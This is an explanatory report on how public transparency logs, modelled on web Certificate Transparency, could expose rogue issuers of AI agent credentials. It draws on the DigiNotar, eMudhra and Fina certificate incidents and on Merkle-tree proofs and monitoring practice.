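# Transparency logs for detecting rogue issuance of AI agent credentials

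## How a public log could expose a rogue issuer of agent credentials

An agent credential is a signed statement that binds an AI agent's name or attributes to a cryptographic key. The issuer vets the agent and signs the statement. The relying party is the website, service or other agent that checks the credential and acts on it. Rogue issuance occurs when an issuer signs a credential that the named agent's owner did not authorise. A transparency log is a public record designed so that anyone can detect whether an old entry has been removed or altered. Web browsers and software distributors already use such logs to expose false certificates and signatures, and the same technique could in principle work for agent credentials.

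Suppose an agent claiming to represent a supplier asks a manufacturer's payment agent to wire $50,000 to a new bank account. The two agents have never dealt with each other, so the supplier's agent presents a credential from an issuer the manufacturer trusts. The payment agent checks that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential has not expired, and that the other agent controls the key named in it. All three checks succeed. They establish that someone able to use the issuer's signing key vouched for the link between the supplier's name and the agent's key, but not that the supplier requested the credential. The checks would also succeed if the issuer were dishonest or a thief had taken control of it.

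Those checks rely on key pairs, signatures, certificates and hash functions. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can share with anyone. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the message and was made with that private key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, and an issuer of certificates is called a certificate authority (CA). A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

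Even an honestly issued credential establishes only who the agent is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential cannot guarantee what its holder will do. The measures described here cannot detect or prevent a wrong invoice sent by a genuine supplier's agent.

### Why issuers become targets

Several bodies called for agent identity systems in 2026. In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, argued that agents which request, store and process government data need a common identity system, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), which relayed a report by Breaking Defense. His office planned to start piloting tools that autumn. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026)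 reports that identifying agents was also a recurring theme at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan's reasons for identifying agents include working out who is liable when an agent overspends and separating legitimate requests from malicious ones. Flanagan also warns that the information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let services link the activities of the person behind it. A public record of credentials might add to this risk.

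If these efforts succeed, many relying parties will depend on a small number of issuers. A thief who steals an agent's private key can impersonate that agent, but one who steals an issuer's signing key can impersonate any agent whose name the issuer's customers would accept. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) described the keys of certificate, time, naming and software update services as high-value targets for hackers, criminals and spy agencies, and the same reasoning applies to issuers of agent credentials. The paper also noted that browsers directly trust dozens of certificate authorities and indirectly trust hundreds. Any one of them, once compromised, can produce a false certificate for any website, so the system is about as secure as its weakest authority. Agent credentials would have the same weakness unless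 relying parties limited which issuers may vouch for which names.

### Routes to rogue issuance

The simplest way a rogue credential gets issued is by mistake, when an issuer's staff or software approves the wrong applicant. In 2001, for example, the certificate authority VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of Microsoft Corporation to someone who falsely claimed to represent the company. An issuer that makes this kind of mistake has a full record of it and good reason to cooperate once someone points it out.

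A thief who copies the issuer's signing key can sign credentials on another machine, leaving no trace in the issuer's own records. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* gives the example of an attacker who obtains a phone maker's signing key. Phones will accept a malicious update signed with that key, and if only one targeted customer receives the update, the signature does not alert the company.

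Issuers commonly guard against theft of the signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and does not release the key. But an intruder who controls the one server that sends requests to the device may be able to sign credentials without the key, for as long as the access lasts. The issuer may later find evidence in its internal records, if the intruder did not delete them. An insider, such as an administrator who takes a bribe, can make the same requests without breaking in, and probably knows which actions set off an alarm.

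The remaining route is a threat, which may be legal (a secret court order) or violent (a gang that threatens an administrator's family). Syta and colleagues warn that governments or well-resourced criminals might coerce or bribe software vendors into signing compromised updates for particular users. An issuer under threat knows what it has signed but cannot or dare not tell anyone. Asking it to revoke the credential (declare it invalid before it expires) may well achieve nothing.

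These differences matter a good deal after discovery, but they don't affect the payment agent's check, because each route produces a credential with a valid signature. Any sign that something is wrong has to come from outside the credential.

### The parties around a log

A public log can expose a rogue issuer by making credentials visible to people other than those who receive them. The issuer, or anyone else who holds a credential, submits it to the log. The log returns a log receipt, its signed promise to record the credential or proof that it has done so, and the agent presents this receipt with the credential. The log also periodically signs a checkpoint, a summary of its size and contents at one moment. A monitor reads the entries and looks for credentials that should not exist. A witness, an independent party, countersigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness signed.

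The model for a public log of agent credentials is Certificate Transparency, the logging system for web certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) says that the logs rely on interested parties, such as the owners of the affected websites, to look for false certificates and take corrective action, and that the logs themselves neither prevent nor detect them.

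The *Claimant Model*, which accompanies Trillian, Google's open-source software for running logs, helps explain why the work falls to those parties. In the model, one party makes a claim, a second acts on it, a third can tell whether it is true, and a fourth deals with parties who make false claims. For web certificates, these are the CA, the browser, the domain owner and the browser's maker. Only the domain owner can tell whether a certificate was authorised, because only the owner knows which certificates it requested. In the payment example, the corresponding parties are the issuer, the payment agent, the supplier, and whoever maintains the manufacturer's list of acceptable issuers.

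The supplier could easily recognise the false credential but never sees it. The impostor shows it only to the manufacturer, which has no reason to ask the supplier about it after checking the signature. In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, the purpose of a log is to let the party that can check a claim find it without help from the party that relied on it.

A signature from the log or a witness is not evidence that an entry is true. A checkpoint commits the log to a particular list of entries, whether or not they are true, and a witness does not examine their contents. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* illustrates this with a log of firmware, the software built into devices. The witness can confirm that entries have only been added, never changed or removed, but it cannot tell legitimate firmware from malicious firmware. Because its task is so narrow, one witness can serve almost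 any log, whereas a monitor has to interpret the entries it reads. A monitor for agent credentials would need a way to tell which agents and keys really belong to the supplier.

### A log of eight entries

A public log needs to let a payment agent confirm, in a fraction of a second, that one credential is on a list of a billion and that nobody has rewritten the list since the agent last looked. Certificate Transparency supports both checks with a Merkle tree, in which every node above the bottom row is the hash of the nodes directly beneath it. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same structure for recording the identities and actions of AI agents.

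Suppose a log holds eight credentials, e1 to e8. The log hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, does the same for the other pairs, and repeats the process on the new hashes until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
                     root
                 /          \
           h1234              h5678
          /     \            /     \
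       h12      h34       h56      h78
      /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
     h1  h2   h3  h4    h5  h6   h7  h8
     |   |    |   |     |   |    |   |
     e1  e2   e3  e4    e5  e6   e7  e8
```

The checkpoint contains the number of entries (eight), the root and the log's signature. If someone later alters e3, then h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change, so the altered list no longer matches the signed checkpoint.

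Laurie and colleagues require the log to put a byte with the value zero in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value one in front of each joined pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, an attacker could present the 64 bytes made up of h1 and h2 as a single entry, and that entry would hash to h12.

In this example, e6 is the credential that the supplier's supposed agent has shown to the payment agent. The payment agent can confirm that e6 is in the log without seeing the other seven credentials by using an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes (h5, h78 and h1234). It hashes e6 to get h6, combines h6 with h5 to get h56, combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root equals the one in the checkpoint, e6 is in the tree. Nobody can make up three hashes that lead from an absent credential to the correct root without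 breaking the hash function.

The proof has one hash for each level that the payment agent climbs. A log of eight entries has three levels, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3, and doubling the size of the log adds only one more. The length of the proof therefore grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. A billion is slightly less than 2 to the power of 30, so an inclusion proof for a log of a billion credentials takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The full list, at perhaps a kilobyte per credential, would be a terabyte.

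A consistency proof shows whether a later checkpoint only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the payment agent kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries and its root was h1234. To connect it to the new checkpoint of size eight, the log has to supply a single hash, h5678. The payment agent combines the old root with h5678 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the log had replaced e3, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash and the comparison would fail.

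One hash is enough here because the tree of four entries is a complete subtree of the tree of eight, but other sizes need more. If the old checkpoint has size three, its root is the hash of h12 and h3. That root doesn't appear in the larger tree, so the log must send four hashes (h3, h4, h12 and h5678) from which the payment agent can rebuild both the old root and the new one. According to Laurie and colleagues, the number of hashes in a consistency proof is at most the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up, plus one, which is 31 for a billion entries.

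Both proofs work equally well for fraudulent and honest credentials. They show that e6 is in the log and that the older entries are unchanged, but they cannot show whether e6 should exist.

### Four conditions for detection

Suppose, then, that e2 is the supplier's genuine credential and that e6 is a rogue one, which the issuer signed for an impostor. For the log to expose the fraud and for the exposure to be of any use, four conditions have to hold:

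1. The rogue credential is in the log.
2. Everyone sees the same log.
3. Someone recognises the entry as false.
4. Someone can act on it.

When all four conditions hold, the supplier's monitor downloads e6, finds a key that the supplier never generated, and raises an alarm. The supplier warns the manufacturer and asks the issuer to revoke the credential. If the issuer does not cooperate, the supplier can take the credential to whoever decides which issuers the manufacturer accepts. The credential is unusually strong evidence because it carries the issuer's own signature.

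An impostor would prefer to keep e6 out of the log, and can still use it if the payment agent accepts credentials without a log receipt. The log then contains seven honest entries, the supplier's monitor reads all seven and correctly reports no problem, and the manufacturer sends $50,000 to a criminal. Thieves with a stolen signing key are especially likely to skip the log, because they sign on their own machines, outside any issuer procedure that would submit the credential. Logging therefore depends on relying parties refusing unlogged credentials, as browsers came to do for web certificates.

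Refusing credentials that lack a receipt forces the impostor to obtain one, but the log may be corrupt or its key may also have been stolen. The log can then present a split view, in which the payment agent gets a list with the rogue credential as the sixth entry, e6, and the supplier gets a list with a harmless credential in that position. Both lists begin with the same four entries, so both pass the consistency check against the old checkpoint, and the inclusion proof for e6 is valid in the payment agent's list. The supplier's monitor checks only the other list, so it doesn't find the rogue credential. However, the two checkpoints of size eight have different roots, so anyone who compares them has proof of the split view. Witnesses make the attack harder, because an honest witness that has countersigned one of these checkpoints will not countersign the other.

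Even a complete log that looks the same to everyone exposes a rogue credential only if someone who knows which credentials are legitimate checks it. If the supplier has no monitor, the rogue credential can sit in public view for weeks, with a correct inclusion proof and several witnesses' signatures, until someone phones about an unpaid invoice. The monitor also needs an accurate list of the supplier's own agents and keys, and the supplier may not have one. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities (the accounts and keys that software uses) in which these outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. They also cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A company that does not know which agents it operates arguably cannot recognise a false one. Frequent renewal adds to the difficulty.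 If a supplier has 1,000 agents and each receives a new credential every day, they generate 365,000 legitimate entries a year, and a monitor has to find the false one among them without human help.

Finally, someone must be able to act on the discovery in time. Laurie and colleagues leave this outside their specification and point to existing business channels, namely asking the CA to revoke the certificate or asking those who maintain lists of trusted CAs to remove the CA. An issuer that made an honest mistake will presumably comply within hours. One acting under a court order may refuse, and if the manufacturer has no other way to reject the credential, the supplier can know about the fraud and still be unable to stop it.

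Detection also takes time, even when everyone cooperates. A receipt in Certificate Transparency is a promise to add the entry within a set period, and the log may serve a checkpoint as old as that period. A false certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice the period before monitors can find it. If the period is 24 hours, the impostor in the payment example would have up to two days, and a wire transfer may take only minutes. The *Claimant Model* distinguishes between acting on a claim at once and verifying it later, and waiting until it is verified. It notes that the case for waiting is stronger when the potential loss is larger. A payment agent might reasonably accept a $20 order immediately but hold a $50,000 transfer to a new account until the supplier has confirmed the key by some other means.

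Syta and colleagues argue that making an authority's statements public is useful even when those who countersign them do little checking, because it raises the risk of rapid detection and so makes a stolen key less useful to anyone who needs to work in secret. This argument is more persuasive for an intelligence agency that hopes to exploit an issuer quietly for years than for a thief who needs only one transfer to clear and can tolerate the supplier finding out the next morning.

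## DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency: refusing certificates that were not logged

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to sign certificates for other people's websites, and an attacker used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. The interception went on for weeks because nobody outside DigiNotar could see what it had signed. Engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency (CT) that year in response.

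### The breach

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch government, reconstructs the intrusion. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, and someone had to activate each key with a smartcard before it would work. But the servers used some keys to sign routine lists of revoked certificates, so those keys were always active and the intruder could use them without a smartcard.

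The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates. According to De Tomas Colatin, in *DigiNotar (2011)*, the names on them included Google, Facebook, Skype and Microsoft.

DigiNotar found some of the rogue certificates itself. On 19 July its staff repaired a broken routine test, which then showed a mismatch between the certificates issued and the company's office records. DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it could find, hired a security firm and, by the end of the month, believed it had contained the problem. It did not tell the public, and it had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com.

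The attacker began using that certificate on a large scale on 4 August. People trying to reach Google were sent to a fraudulent copy of the site, probably through false entries planted in the servers that translate website names into network addresses. The certificate made the copy look genuine, so the attacker could collect passwords and read email. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still valid. The server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different network addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The standard practice at the time was to return "good" for any serial number not listed as revoked, so revocation gave no protection against a certificate that the issuer did not know about.

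The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning in the Chrome browser. Chrome had an extra check for Google's websites and rejected the certificate even though DigiNotar's signature on it was valid. Other websites had no such protection. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs did so. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Browser makers later removed Symantec and Entrust from their lists as well.

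### Why nobody could list what DigiNotar had signed

In 2011 a CA gave each certificate to the customer and kept the only full list of the certificates it had issued. Outsiders saw a certificate only when a server presented it to them. To find out which certificates existed for google.com, Google would have had to ask every CA that browsers trusted and hope that each one knew what it had issued and answered honestly.

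DigiNotar did not have a reliable record of the certificates it had issued. Its records were on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that someone had deleted entries from them. For 198 of the 531 rogue certificates, the investigators found a trace in a log file but no copy of the certificate. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The intruder could have saved a copy of the database, issued more certificates and then restored the copy, which would have removed all the evidence. The software may also have allowed the intruder to reproduce a legitimate certificate with the same serial number and dates but a different key.

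The investigators concluded that rogue certificates could exist even where the logs showed no suspicious entries. No one could therefore reliably tell good certificates from bad, and DigiNotar's customers lost nearly all of theirs. An append-only log run by a different organisation would have survived the intrusion, because access to the CA's servers would not have let the intruder delete its entries. However, it would have helped only if the intruder had been forced to log the rogue certificates.

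### How a logged certificate is made

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines the protocol that CAs use today, in which the log receipt is called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The simplest place to carry an SCT is inside the certificate, because websites already send their certificates to browsers and need no new software to send a slightly longer one.

This creates a circular problem. The CA's signature covers everything in the certificate, including any SCT, so the CA cannot finish the certificate until it has the SCT. But the log cannot sign a receipt for a finished certificate that doesn't exist yet, and inserting the receipt afterwards would change the certificate and invalidate the CA's signature. The solution is a precertificate, a signed draft that the CA can log before it issues the real thing. The process works as follows:

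1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the website's name and draws up the contents of the certificate, including the name, public key, serial number and dates.
2. The CA adds a "poison" extension, a marker that makes ordinary software reject the document as a certificate, and signs the result. This is the precertificate.
3. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs, together with the certificates that link it to a root certificate (the top-level certificate of a trusted CA). Each log checks these links, which keeps out junk and identifies the CA responsible for the entry.
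4. Each log immediately returns an SCT. It contains the log's identity, the time, and a signature over the time and the certificate's contents without the poison. With it, the log promises to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
5. The CA removes the poison, inserts the SCTs and signs the final certificate.
6. The website sends the final certificate to a browser. The browser checks the CA's signature, then removes the SCTs to recover the contents that the logs signed, and checks each log's signature against a list of approved logs and their public keys.

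Meanwhile, each log adds the precertificate to its Merkle tree, where monitors can read it. The final certificate may never appear in the log, so monitors have to treat the precertificate as evidence that a certificate exists or soon will. Laurie and colleagues therefore made the CA's signature on a precertificate binding. A CA that signs a precertificate for the wrong party is as much at fault as if it had issued the final certificate.

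A precertificate and its final certificate are both in the standard certificate format and have the same serial number, although the standard requires every certificate from a CA to have a different one. Laurie and colleagues fixed this in 2021 by giving precertificates another format in version 2.0 of the protocol. That version formally replaced the first, but the industry has not adopted it.

A server can also send its SCTs separately from the certificate, which removes the circular problem and the need for a precertificate, but most web servers don't support this. A new protocol for AI agents would have no old servers to accommodate, so agents could present the credential and the receipt together. Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed format for the web, would make logging part of issuance.

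### What browsers demand

Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that Chrome rejects any publicly trusted web certificate issued after 30 April 2018 unless it meets the CT requirements. Firefox began enforcing similar requirements on desktop in February 2025 and on Android in November 2025.

Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days must contain SCTs from at least two logs, or at least three if it is valid for longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. At least one must still be on Chrome's approved list when the browser checks the certificate, but the others may have been retired since they issued their SCTs.

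Apple requires the same number of logs. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) set the requirement at two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for those valid for 181 to 398 days. Apple counts at most one SCT per operator towards the two and at most two per operator towards the three, so in both cases a certificate needs SCTs from at least two operators. A certificate that does not meet the requirement can break connections in apps on Apple devices as well as in Safari.

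Under these rules, Chrome, Safari and Firefox would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate if it had no SCTs. To get SCTs, the intruder would have had to submit a precertificate to logs run by two different organisations. Each log would then have published an entry with Google's name and DigiNotar's signature on it, which the intruder could not have erased. To avoid publication, the intruder would have had to corrupt both log operators or steal both of their keys, as well as break into DigiNotar.

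Refusing unlogged certificates therefore satisfies the first condition, that the rogue credential is in the log, as long as log operators add every certificate they have promised to add. It works whether the CA made a mistake, lost its key or acted under threat, because the browser enforces the rule without the CA's cooperation. But it does not ensure that anyone reads the entry. In 2025, for instance, Cloudflare overlooked logged certificates for one of its services that the Croatian CA Fina had wrongly issued.

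The rule also allows CAs to issue certificates without logging them. Google does not count this as a violation, but Chrome refuses the certificates. The logs therefore cover the certificates that enforcing browsers will accept, rather than everything CAs have signed. That is enough to detect impostors as long as every relying party enforces the rule.

### eMudhra's keys and the software that does not check

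This arrangement was tested on 17 October 2026, when a researcher told Google that the private keys of eight of the Indian CA eMudhra's intermediate certificates (which a CA uses for everyday signing) were not secret. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness, so anyone could forge a certificate for any website. Markovic (2026) reported in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that recovering a key took less than a second. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, Zeltser (2026) traces the error to a faulty script that eMudhra used to create the keys in April 2025.

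Anyone who noticed the weakness could therefore have forged certificates for about 18 months, and eMudhra's own records could not show whether someone had. The CT logs gave a partial answer. Zeltser reports that they contained no certificates from the eight intermediates before browsers blocked those intermediates, so attackers could not have used forged ones against Chrome or any other software that enforces CT. Missing entries were good evidence here, though they had proved nothing at DigiNotar, because this software would have rejected an unlogged certificate unless at least two log operators had broken their promises to log it.

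Most software other than browsers provides no such assurance. Command-line tools and programming libraries generally check the CA's signature and the expiry date but don't require SCTs. A forger could have used an unlogged eMudhra certificate against them at any time in those 18 months, and no monitor would have found it.

Many of these programs were also slower to block the compromised keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) records that Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys on 17 October, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Many other programs needed software updates because they do not read the browser makers' lists of revoked certificates. Jackson lists fixes for the Go language, the certificate collection that many Python programs use, and Ubuntu Linux, while fixes for Node.js were still pending. On Apple computers, the built-in version of curl, a common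 tool for fetching web pages, kept trusting the compromised certificates after the operating system had blocked them, because it reads a separate file.

This gap especially affects AI agents, many of which reach websites through these libraries and tools. A payment agent that uses an ordinary Python library would probably accept an unlogged website certificate today, although its owner's browser would reject it. Logging agent credentials would achieve little if the agents that rely on them also accepted unlogged ones.

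Even browsers do not always enforce the rule. Company administrators can exempt some certificates through Chrome's enterprise settings. Chrome also stops enforcing CT if it has not updated its list of approved logs for 70 days, because an old list would make it reject good certificates recorded in newer logs. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Firefox has the same time limit and that Apple's published policy does not mention one. This compromise is reasonable for someone reading the news, but a payment agent with an out-of-date list should arguably stop making large transfers rather than silently go back to accepting unlogged credentials.

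Nearly seven years passed between the DigiNotar breach and Chrome's general requirement that certificates be logged. In 2013, a browser that refused unlogged certificates would have rejected almost every certificate on the web, so Google had to wait for CAs to change how they issued them. Agent credentials are new enough that relying parties can require receipts from the start, but this will become harder as issuers hand out more unlogged credentials.

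### The logs in 2026

In early December 2026, ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, an index of the public logs, covered 84 active logs and 115 that were archived or no longer accepted entries. Together, the logs held 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates. Entries outnumber certificates by more than four to one, partly because each certificate needs SCTs from at least two logs and some CAs log both the precertificate and the final certificate.

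There are fewer log operators than logs, because one operator may run many. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires operators to divide their logs by date, so that each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period and eventually stops growing. The main operators include Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo.

Google, DigiCert, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo are also CAs, and may record their own certificates in their own logs. The requirement for two operators prevents a CA from relying only on its own logs. Google also makes the most widely used browser and decides which logs that browser accepts. Issuers of agent credentials would need a similar arrangement, and someone would have to decide which logs to accept.

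The logs also reveal a good deal about honest website owners. ctlogs.dev lists 6.8 billion distinct host names, including many no longer in use, and advertises its data for mapping a company's exposed systems. A log of agent credentials with readable names could likewise give competitors and criminals a list of a company's agents and the date each first appeared.

A log built to the 2013 specification runs a program to look up entries and compute proofs for each request. Operators have begun to use a newer kind of log, which publishes its Merkle tree as static files called tiles, each holding a small section of the tree. An ordinary web server can deliver the tiles, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. Google has accepted these static logs since April 2025.

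Static logs also publish new entries much faster. A log must add each entry within a set time of signing its SCT, called the maximum merge delay. Apple allows 24 hours for the older kind of log and one minute for static logs, and Google has the same one-minute limit. A false certificate can therefore be in use for at most a minute before it appears in the log, instead of up to a day. A monitor that reacted automatically might then stop a wire transfer that takes an hour to clear.

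*Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a static log under heavy load. Someone began copying large numbers of certificates into the log, which raised submissions from about 20 per second to between 100 and 400. A day later, a badly configured database and a software bug made the log reject most submissions for about 30 minutes. It recovered as soon as the operators blocked the source of the extra traffic.

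The failure did not damage the record. Monitors could still read the log, because its static files do not depend on the database that had slowed down. The log also kept every certificate it had accepted and added each one within its 60-second limit. Its software signs an SCT only after adding the entry and publishing a new checkpoint, so a slowdown delays SCTs but cannot produce one for a missing entry.

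A short outage at one log does little harm on the web, since a CA can use another. The risk would be greater for agent credentials if there were only one log and the credentials expired every day. During an outage, relying parties that required receipts would refuse honest agents once their old credentials expired. The relying parties' operators would then be under pressure to disable the check, which would help impostors.

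A stolen log key is worse than an outage because the thief can sign SCTs for certificates the log never recorded. In May 2020 Apple retired a log run by DigiCert after a possible compromise of its signing key. To avoid breaking existing websites, Apple continued to count SCTs the log had signed before the retirement date. A thief could exploit this by backdating a false SCT. But a certificate with embedded SCTs also needs at least one from a log that is still approved. The thief would therefore have to submit the certificate to a working log, where monitors could find it.

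## Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1: a logged error that its victim missed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina signed twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without authorisation from Cloudflare, the network company that runs a public service there. Fina recorded the certificates in the public CT logs. Cloudflare operates CT logs and offers a service that warns customers about new certificates for their websites, but it learned about these from outsiders, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one.

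The service at 1.1.1.1 is a DNS resolver, which translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. A device needs a resolver to look up names, so it connects to the resolver itself by numerical address, and the resolver's certificate has to contain that address. Someone with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and the ability to intercept a device's traffic could pose as the resolver, read the device's queries and send its user to fraudulent websites.

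### Eighteen months in public view

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. Fina revoked four of the others within five minutes, but the remaining seven stayed valid for nine to 102 days.

The certificates looked like tests. The one Cloudflare published named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the website names listed beside 1.1.1.1, such as test12.hr, did not exist. Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its production systems and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. Fina's incident report, Perincic's *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, also describes them solely as internal tests.

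On 1 September 2025 someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for disclosing security flaws, one on 2 September and one early on 3 September, and its staff misfiled both. Later on 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, described three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare's engineers saw it and replied about half an hour later. They alerted Fina and Microsoft, and Microsoft began blocking the certificates nine hours after that. Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

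By searching the logs, other readers of the list soon found more of Fina's mistakes, including a certificate for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and several for names containing spaces. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the part of Fina responsible, few enough for one person to read through. It also pointed out that attackers can search the logs in the same way to find careless CAs worth attacking.

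Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing the certificates. First, its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Second, it had too little filtering to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders itself, and its staff could not review them all by hand. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains. If Cloudflare had fixed only the first problem, the twelve new alerts would have been mixed in with more alerts than its staff could review.

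### Why Cloudflare called the detection lucky

Fina's certificates were in the logs, but Fina was not required to log them. Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, notes that the industry's main rules for issuing certificates do not require logging. Browser and operating system makers do not require CAs to log certificates either, as Rob Stradling, a co-author of the CT standard, confirmed in the discussion that followed Ayer's *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025). In the same discussion, Jeremy Rowley said that Microsoft had planned such a requirement but changed it before it took effect.

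Certificate authorities usually have an incentive to log certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but that incentive was weak for Fina. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, so they would have rejected its certificates, logged or not. Windows did trust Fina. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports tests showing that Microsoft's Edge browser enforces CT. Most DNS clients, the programs that connect to resolvers, do not. An attacker with an unlogged Fina certificate could therefore have deceived a DNS client on Windows, and Cloudflare could not have found the certificate even with a perfect monitor.

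Nobody outside Fina can confirm what happened to the private keys. Fina told Cloudflare, and later iTnews (*Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*), that the keys never left its systems and that it destroyed them before revoking the certificates. Cloudflare replied that it had no way to verify this. It searched historical routing data for signs that someone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1 and found none. However, an attacker on the network between a user and Cloudflare could have intercepted the connection without Cloudflare being able to detect it. A log entry shows that a certificate exists, but not who holds its private key or what they did with it.

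### Matching keys to cut false alarms

Customers of Cloudflare's monitoring service had the same problem with noisy alerts as Cloudflare's own staff. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the service covers more than 650,000 customer domains and used to send an email for every new certificate. Cloudflare orders most of these certificates for its customers and may renew each one six times a year. One customer turned the alerts off for every site and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

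Cloudflare could not reliably suppress alerts about certificates it had ordered itself, because the system that ordered them did not share information in time with the system that read the logs and sent alerts. The alerting system identified each certificate by a hash of its contents. The ordering system could not compute that hash until the CA delivered the final certificate, and by then the precertificate was already in the log. If the alerting system looked up the precertificate before the final certificate arrived, it would find no record of it and send a false alarm.

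Cloudflare solved this by matching public keys. Its ordering system creates a new key pair for every certificate and records a hash of the public key before requesting the certificate from the CA. When the alerting system finds a log entry for a customer's domain, it hashes the public key in the entry and checks the ordering system's records for that hash. It emails the customer unless it finds a match, which shows that Cloudflare ordered the certificate. Customers therefore still get alerts about certificates they obtained elsewhere and uploaded to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) dates the new filter to 13 August 2026, almost a year after the Fina incident.

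SSLMate, which sells a rival monitor called Cert Spotter, recommends the same order. Its *Cert Spotter Authorization API* advises customers to register a public key before they request a certificate, because if they wait for the certificate to arrive, an alert may already have gone out.

### Rogue credentials for a known key

Key matching catches an ordinary rogue credential, because the impostor's new key is not in the owner's records. It can miss a rogue credential that contains a key the owner has already recorded. Yang and Nakarikanti argue that such a certificate must be Cloudflare's own, because only Cloudflare has the private key needed to create a valid signing request (the message in which an applicant proves to a CA that it holds the key). But a rogue issuer can copy a public key from any log entry and sign a new credential for it without a signing request, and the monitor will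 treat that credential as legitimate.

Usually this does no harm, because the impostor cannot use the credential without the private key. It is dangerous when someone else has a copy of that key. Ferry and Valadon (2026), in *Private key leaks insights from certificate transparency*, extracted 945,560 different private keys from a collection of leaks going back to 2021. Suppose a thief steals the private key of the supplier's agent, and the supplier notices and revokes the credential. A corrupt issuer could then sign a new credential for the stolen key. If the supplier still has the old key in its records, its monitor raises no alert, and the thief can keep impersonating the agent for as long as the issuer keeps signing.

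Agent credentials may also state what an agent is allowed to do, so a monitor that compares only keys would miss a rogue credential that changes only the agent's permissions. For example, an employee who controls a purchasing agent with a $500 limit might bribe someone at the issuer to sign a credential for the same agent and key with a $50,000 limit.

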